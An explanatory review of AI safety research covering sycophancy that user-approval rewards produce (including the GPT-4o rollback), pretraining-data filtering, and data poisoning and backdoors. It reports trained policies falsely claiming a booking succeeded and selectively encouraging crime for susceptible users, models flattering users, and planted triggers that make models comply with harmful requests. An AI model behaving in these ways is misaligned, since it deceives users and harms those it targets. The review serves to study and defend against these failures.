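Williams and colleagues trained a policy directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models, using repeated rounds of KTO. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the simulated users disliked hearing about it, so the policy learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, the users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and the policy learned to provide it.

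The policy learned this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. It identified those users from their profile descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. The trained policy scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies did not work well. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying and began talking users out of booking instead.

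All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it, whether innocently or as a deliberate attack. Hired labellers are less exposed to this kind of targeting because a policy usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

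OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that by the weekend users were complaining about excessive praise. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

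The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI stated these changes as fact but was more tentative about what caused the sycophancy. Its first statement, on 29 April, said simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, its "early assessment" was that each change may have played a part. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

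The medicine example shows how an added reward can weaken an existing one. The original reward model scored the clear answer at 1.2 and the flattering one at −0.5, a gap of 1.7. Suppose the developer adds a tenth of the difference between thumbs up and thumbs down from the table of reactions. The scores become 1.6 and 0.9, which narrows the clear answer's lead to 0.7. At the exact optimum with β = 1, training would now multiply the odds of the clear answer over the flattering one by 2.0 instead of 5.5. If two other changes each narrowed the gap by 0.4, the flattering answer would score higher only if the developer made all three changes.

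OpenAI has not published the weights it used or a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

The account of OpenAI's review is firmer. The update did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's specification discourages it and staff had discussed the risk. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later said "was the wrong call".

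The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded. A test like those of Sharma and colleagues would probably have found it. A tester could ask for comments on the same business plan twice, claiming to be its author only the second time, and compare the praise. Training a version without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would also have shown what they contributed.

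OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or poor personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It planned to add a trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes address what went wrong in April. They are less certain to catch sycophancy aimed at a few susceptible users, which the standard tests missed in the simulations.

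OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and mentions outside studies that also found later models safer. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o. News reports have linked several deaths to long conversations with the model, but these links don't establish that the model caused the deaths.

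### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Meta published a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's account lacks. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
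|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from 1 heart per 1,000 messages to 1.28. Safety scores also fell somewhat. The answers became more cheerful without becoming longer, and they were more likely to end the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, and the version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. The reward model had predicted approval well for ten earlier models, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores and the hearts they received. It became less reliable once a model was trained to maximise its score, as in other cases of over-optimisation.

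Training a model to sound friendlier can make it less accurate, even when user approval isn't used as a reward. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a false belief.

Much sycophancy also appears before any preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each training stage. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Developers who clean up only their preference data would therefore leave most of the sycophancy in place.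 But these models learned from pairs of answers, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product, so the result doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o.

Researchers disagree about how early some of this behaviour begins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every model with later training did. But the base models Yang and colleagues tested gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Base models aren't trained to hold conversations, so the difference may come from how each team prompted them.

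*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. This could explain why preference training has such mixed effects. Developers can check for this condition before training by drawing many answers from the model, scoring them, and seeing whether the highest-scoring answers are more sycophantic than the rest.

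### The goblins

The same kind of check eventually explained a stranger habit, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

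The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, in which the model was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response elsewhere.

The personality's instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It compared outputs that the model had written for the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. Unlike the users' thumbs ratings in GPT-4o's training, this reward came from the developers, who wanted playful language and accidentally rewarded one form of it.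 Even if mentioning a goblin made an answer only 20% more likely to survive each round of selection, rare goblin mentions would become about six times as common after ten rounds.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only when those instructions were present. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, which is plausible because the same parameters produce both kinds of response.

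Reusing model outputs for fine-tuning can also spread a verbal habit. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model that learns from such examples mentions these creatures more often, and some of its outputs may enter the next dataset. OpenAI did not report how much of the increase in these mentions the examples caused.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of training data. The filter needed care because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still overused creature words, and OpenAI added an instruction against this in Codex, its coding tool.

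An ordinary quality test would have missed the goblins, because an answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct, helpful and safe. Comparing word counts between successive models would have been more useful, but only with a large sample. Suppose a word appears in 1 in 10,000 answers and then becomes 175% more common. In 100,000 answers from each model, its count would rise from about 10 to about 28. If developers compared 20,000 equally rare words, dozens could rise that much by luck. In a million answers from each model, the count would rise from about 100 to about 275, which would almost never happen by luck.

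Counting words reveals a habit only after training has begun to spread it. OpenAI could have found the cause earlier by checking what the style reward favoured. If it had recorded which model and personality wrote each reused example, it could have kept Nerdy outputs out of general fine-tuning data.

### Using reactions to find faults

Users noticed the sycophancy within days of launch, after the model had passed OpenAI's tests. Their complaints about another model, GPT-5.1, led to the first count of goblins. Users see far more answers than any team of testers and sometimes know things that testers don't, such as whether a booking exists, so rejecting their feedback altogether would waste information.

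It is safer for developers to use a reaction as a reason to examine an answer. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers about medicines are wrong, and users press thumbs down on 5% of the wrong answers and 0.5% of the right ones. They would flag 50 wrong answers and 495 right ones. A pharmacist who checked these 545 answers would find errors in about 9% of them, compared with 1% in a random sample. She could also record what was wrong with each incorrect answer, and developers could train on her corrections.

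A user may give a correct warning a thumbs-down because it spoiled her evening. If a pharmacist reviews the ratings, this one wastes a minute of the pharmacist's time. If the rating goes straight into the reward, it teaches the model to give fewer such warnings. With enough disappointed users, the correct warning could get more thumbs-downs than a wrong answer, and training would then favour the wrong answer. A pharmacist would still find the error in the wrong answer whenever someone reported it.

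The pharmacist also needs a random sample of the answers that nobody marked down, because 950 of the 1,000 wrong answers are among them. Some of those 950 probably have a thumbs up.

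## Filtering harmful text out of the pretraining corpus, 2025 and 2026

Preference training, best-of-n selection and output filters all come after pretraining. They change which answers a model tends to give or which ones users see, but most of what the model learned from its corpus stays in its parameters, also called weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep these safeguards in place. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model without an output filter and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies.

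*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods meant to make open models resist tampering, and finds that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo them, where a step is one update of the parameters on a small batch of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Both teams therefore tried to stop models from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place.

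Developers had filtered corpora for years, but mostly for purposes other than removing harmful text. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most rely on simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from particular web addresses or with explicit profanity. A soberly written paper on how a virus spreads would pass these filters.

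### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used biological weapons as their example. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

Their filter has two stages. A language model first listed the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects, and a program searched the corpus for those terms. This search took very little computation, and the 91.58% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of the terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. A small classifier then judged the rest. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, including expert-labelled examples of both worrying and ordinary biology. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed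 to train the model.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage on more carefully selected text. The weak version did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Most of the filtering in the experiment therefore used only the keyword list.

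The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. It repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that training was equally long for all the models.

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a harder test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They showed no apparent overall decline in general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

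Circuit breaking is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Before anyone tampered with the models, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder test.

### What the filtered models withstood

The filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the same 24,453 documents they had used to build the keyword list, so the attack supplied the kind of text that the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged.

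O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. The difficulty of getting this text would probably stop an amateur, but it is less likely to stop a well-funded group with its own biologists.

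Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using harmful information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the summary of the right scientific paper. Filtered models answered well when given the summaries, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defences complement each other. When attackers fine-tuned a model before giving it the summaries, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the right passage could also read it without the model's help, which limits how much this attack adds.

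The team also tried to mislead the filtered models about the subject of the removed documents. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false facts, then added these versions to the final stage of training. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

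### Removing words instead of documents

Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. If 50 words of a 1,000-word article are dangerous, a filter that works on whole documents must either delete the 950 harmless words or keep the 50 dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology. Medicine is common enough in web text for small models to learn, so they could test whether filtering had worked. A model without medical knowledge would, however, be no help to the user who asks about alcohol and her tablets.

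To label tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked 600 that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule catches whole phrases, so that "insert the" is labelled along with "catheter". Labelling an entire corpus this way would take too much computation, so they trained a small classifier on a sample of these labels and used it to label the rest.

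They then tried two ways of filtering. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original token. Hiding the tokens makes some sentences incoherent but removes more of the medical knowledge.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At every size, filtering tokens removed more medical ability than filtering documents, and it did less damage to biology ability for a given loss of medical ability. With its medical tokens hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The ranking of the two methods is much better supported than the exact figure of 7,000, because the models spanned only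 about two orders of magnitude in computation and the comparison presumably extrapolates below the smallest model.

On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. But they still answered medical questions, and one told a user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A developer who removes a subject therefore still has to train the model to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with hidden tokens unexpectedly refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

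In the largest models, hostile fine-tuning also needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the missing knowledge after token removal as after a leading method for making a trained model forget. As models grew, fine-tuning needed a smaller share of the original training computation to restore the knowledge after either method, but this share fell more slowly for token removal.

Random label errors do more harm in filtering than in preference data, where they shrink the differences between scores but leave the ranking largely intact. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, because a model can learn from the few medical passages that slip through. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model on what remains, but aggressive filtering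 made the models somewhat worse at everything.

### Rewriting and tagging

Developers can also keep harmful documents in the corpus but rewrite them or tag the harmful passages. Maini and colleagues combined both methods with filtering in 2025 to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A classifier rated documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and a well-behaved model rewrote unsafe text into a safer version. A model can still learn from a rewritten document that a practice exists and why it is dangerous, whereas deleting the document removes that information.

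Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, later tested SafeLM with direct harmful requests, and almost none succeeded. But an ordinary model with safety fine-tuning did equally well, so the result provides little evidence about the value of rewriting. When attackers manipulated the prompt or wrote the beginning of the reply, SafeLM complied more often than Li and colleagues' own model.

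Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025) at China Mobile used tags more broadly in *JT-Safe*, labelling documents with their date, place, author, source, intended audience and safety risks. The tags are meant to teach a model to treat a claim in a respected journal differently from the same claim in an anonymous post, a distinction that ordinary pretraining never makes explicit. The researchers trained an existing 35-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens of such text. It scored 1.79% higher on average than a Qwen model of similar size on tests of safety and trustworthiness. This is weak evidence for the tags, because the gap is small and the two models differ in many other ways.

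### The dispute over toxic text

Rewriting and tagging appeal to developers partly because deletion can backfire. Maini and colleagues, and separately Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025), trained models on corpora with toxic and other harmful text filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues report that both teams found these models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt after safety fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. The two teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model trained on almost no insults may have no clear internal representation of them for later training to suppress.

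This seems to contradict the biology results. O'Brien and colleagues examined Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering had not consistently made them more resistant to hostile fine-tuning either. They attribute this to a difference between knowledge and behaviour. A model can learn precise scientific facts only from the few documents that contain them, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning them. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a bad request, doesn't depend on any particular document, since a model can put together an insult from words it has seen in polite text.

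Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation for why their filtered models learned to refuse so well. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text, whereas recognising toxicity requires detecting bad combinations of familiar words. The filtered models struggled with the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease. A developer who removes two dangerous subjects may therefore find it hard to train different responses to each.

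The distinction between knowledge and behaviour fits the published results, but it was proposed as a hypothesis after those results were known. A better test would remove technical knowledge from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, then give both models the same later training and the same attacks. For now, the evidence supports deleting detailed technical text about weapons, but is much weaker for deleting abusive text.

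### Adding text about well-behaved AI

A corpus also contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on deception. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it more likely to behave badly.

The researchers wrote 4,174 short scenarios with Claude's help, each with a good and a bad option. In one, a model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. They then trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on an ordinary corpus. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic text, such as news stories, papers and fiction.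 The AI systems in this text chose the bad option in one model's corpus and the good option in the other's. The researchers wrote this text for only some of the scenarios and held the others back.

| Training text | Bad option chosen, scenarios covered by the synthetic text | Bad option chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
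| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it also worked on scenarios that the synthetic text did not cover. Tice and colleagues suggest a reason similar to one raised in the dispute over toxic text. In many of their good examples, the AI considers the bad option and rejects it, whereas the filtered corpus contains very little about such choices.

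The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Each scenario has two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the bad one 50% of the time. Models with no real preference could therefore produce the rates of 45% and 51%, but not 9%.

After the models received the same fine-tuning and preference training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples still chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers think early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for later training to correct, which would again support the view that some bad text is useful.

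The good examples lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting well with real tools and real consequences, and models of this size are too weak to be tested on that.

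### When safe text adds up to unsafe behaviour

A model trained on a corpus with no harmful documents may still be unsafe. Li and colleagues showed this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, where they could control every fact. Some texts started from a drug and listed its effects, including dangerous side effects that a patient might reasonably ask about. Others started from an effect and gave a drug that produces it. They counted a text as harmful only if it started from a dangerous effect, because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug.

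They trained small models on different versions of this world, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and attacked them in two ways. The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer.

| Training text | Attacker writes the start of the reply | After fine-tuning on harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful texts rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
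| Every mention of a dangerous effect removed | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Harmful texts removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The training data for the models in the first row didn't include which drug to use for a given harm. The models could still infer it, because the data included the fact that a particular drug causes heart failure, and they had learned from harmless examples how to get from an effect back to a drug. Removing the side effects from the data as well made the models safe, but their accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

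The researchers designed this world to make its facts easy to combine, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does in real text. Working out instructions for a weapon would usually require many more steps than reversing one sentence. But larger models are better at combining steps, and a filter that checks one document at a time cannot detect what several documents imply together.

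The last row shows Li and colleagues' own remedy, which they call safety reflection. They split each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to add a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. The document ends after an unsafe verdict. The model therefore learns to judge text as it learns to write, and to stop when the text turns harmful. Later fine-tuning uses the same format.

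Li and colleagues also tried this on real web text, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The model withstood manipulated prompts and pre-written replies better than both SafeLM and an ordinary safety-trained model. However, they assume that attackers can reach the model only through the developer's own service. Someone who had the weights could try to remove the verdicts through further training or simply make the software ignore them, so the method is less suited to the open models that first renewed researchers' interest in the corpus.

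### A character from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, also added comments to the corpus, but theirs express values as well as judging safety. They assume that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer and that later training builds the assistant from whichever ones are available, so they wanted the corpus to include the character they were aiming for.

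The researchers wrote a list of principles and had a language model comment on about 10% of the documents in the first person, as an assistant who holds those principles. Half of these documents were harmful and half were not, so that the assistant character would not appear only alongside harmful text. The comments averaged 53 tokens each and added about 0.55% to the training text. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some models were trained with the comments throughout pretraining, some with them only near the end, and some without them.

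The models trained on the comments from the start followed the principles best. They also made better choices in moral dilemmas not covered in training, and ranked truthfulness and justice above other values, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. Comments introduced near the end of training did not improve choices in the dilemmas, but they were enough to protect against attempts to talk the model into harmful answers, and sometimes did so better than early comments.

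All of these benefits depended on later fine-tuning the model on conversations in the same character's voice, and they shrank when the team used ordinary answers instead. A developer who adopts the method therefore has to rebuild both the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets.

Tice and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about timing. Adding a billion tokens at the very end of pretraining, half of them synthetic, reduced the rate of bad choices to 15.2%, measured after all later training. Spreading ten times as much synthetic text over all of pretraining reduced it to 13.2%. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' synthetic text described choices much like the ones in the test, which a model can pick up quickly, while Minder and colleagues tested whether general principles carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas. Scale may also matter. In Minder and colleagues' work, the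 benefit of starting early, as measured on the dilemmas, grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 between their smaller and larger models.

If late additions are enough, a developer can improve an existing model in days and try again if the first attempt fails, but if values have to be there from the start, every correction requires pretraining again.

### Lost science and costly experiments

The figures in *Deep Ignorance* give a rough idea of how much harmless text a keyword list removes. In the final training stage, the list flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier would have removed only 4.96%, so it rated 47% of the flagged documents acceptable. If the proportion was similar in pretraining, the list discarded about 4% of the whole corpus unnecessarily. The terms included "pathogen", and a leaflet about food poisoning could easily contain two such words.

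The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their general tests showed no harm. But standard tests include few questions on subjects such as vaccine research, so a model could lose useful knowledge there without its average score changing. Rathi and Radford found that their token filter slightly reduced performance in biology, a neighbouring subject.

Some knowledge is both dangerous and useful, so filtering it out loses something useful however accurate the classifier is. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The developer could make the complete model by adding the missing subject to the filtered one, rather than training two models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database that the filtered model can consult. This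 relies on the model's ability to use information in its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. Both arrangements require the developer to control access, so neither helps the users of a model with public weights.

Experiments on pretraining are also expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, which would cost about $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The team could not afford to repeat its runs with different random starting points, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance. Apart from China Mobile's, the largest models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters.

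Whether the results hold for much larger models is therefore a guess. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, which is encouraging. They also warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses or from material it finds with a search tool.

### What developers disclose

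In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work. This suggests that filtering is common, though the laboratories' methods may differ from those in the experiments above.

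Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more specific account. It covers a model with public weights and 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text. The company removed duplicates, partly to reduce memorisation, filtered out sexual and similar content, and deleted sensitive personal information. The report does not give the amounts removed. The company plans to add detection tailored to individual harms, so the filtering it describes for Beam was of the older, general kind.

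Reflection AI relied mainly on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to address weapons and other serious harms. It reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, and judges that releasing the model adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open models. Further fine-tuning has repeatedly removed this kind of learned refusal from other models.

Some smaller projects describe their rules in more detail. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for mobile phones, explains that its filter removes a document only when the proportion of profane words is high enough, because a page with one swear word may still be useful. Feng and colleagues list the subjects that China Mobile's safety filter removes, which include pornography, illegal activity, advertising and politics. As this list shows, developers use the word "safety" for quite different decisions about what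 to exclude from training data. Users of a closed model can rarely find out which of those decisions its developer made.

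## Poisoned data and harmful traits that pass inspection, 2023 to 2026

Filters for dangerous or abusive text look for documents that a careful reader would recognise as harmful. Some training data damage a model even though each document looks acceptable on its own. Sometimes an attacker has planted the data. In other cases they come from an ordinary dataset or another model, and nobody meant any harm.

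### Documents planted on the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could alter a model's training data, which most early research on data poisoning had assumed. The researchers studied ten datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. An address can change owners, so a developer who downloads the images later may not get what the dataset's makers saw. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. They bought a few such addresses, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

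Poisoning much less than 0.01% of a dataset can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of one dataset. A model trained on that copy misclassified their target picture 60% of the time.

Text datasets have a similar weakness. Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and a false edit stays in any copy made while it is live, even if an editor removes it within the hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of English articles, although they expected blocks and rate limits to keep the real figure lower. The median for Wikipedias in other languages was 8.2%.

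They looked for signs that anyone had tampered with two of the image datasets and found none. There is now better evidence of attempts to influence models through text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers build their corpora. The audit found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, almost certainly to shape what language models write. But finding text in the archive doesn't show that it changed any particular model, because developers discard much of what crawlers collect.

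In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would reach a pretraining corpus. They simulated comments on web pages, without posting any, and followed them through the usual cleaning steps. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these figures give a chance of about 0.13%, or 1 in 750, that a given page would carry a planted comment into the corpus. No text planted in advertisements reached the corpus.

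### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

Whether a chance of 1 in 750 is reassuring depends on how many documents an attacker needs. Researchers had usually expressed this number as a share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the share determines an attack's success. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

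The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The table compares what an attacker would need under each rule, starting from the smallest model.

| Size of corpus | Documents needed if the share matters | Documents needed if the number matters | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
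| 15.1 trillion tokens (largest K2-Horizon model) | 315,000 | 250 | 0.000003% |

If the number of planted documents matters rather than their share of the corpus, a larger corpus doesn't protect a model by diluting the planted text, and it makes that text harder to find. For example, if documents average 1,000 tokens, the middle row's corpus contains 260 million of them, and a team that read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one planted document. The last row is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens.

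The planted behaviour was mild. The models wrote gibberish after a particular phrase and normal text otherwise. Behaviour that appears only after such a trigger is called a backdoor. The models did not learn to lie, leak data or help with crimes, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

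Souly and colleagues also tested a more serious backdoor, added during fine-tuning, that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In another experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean text continued.

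At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to make attempts on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. They consider this feasible with automation. Anthropic argues that defenders still have some advantage, because an attacker has to commit to the planted text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model.

### Surviving the later stages of training

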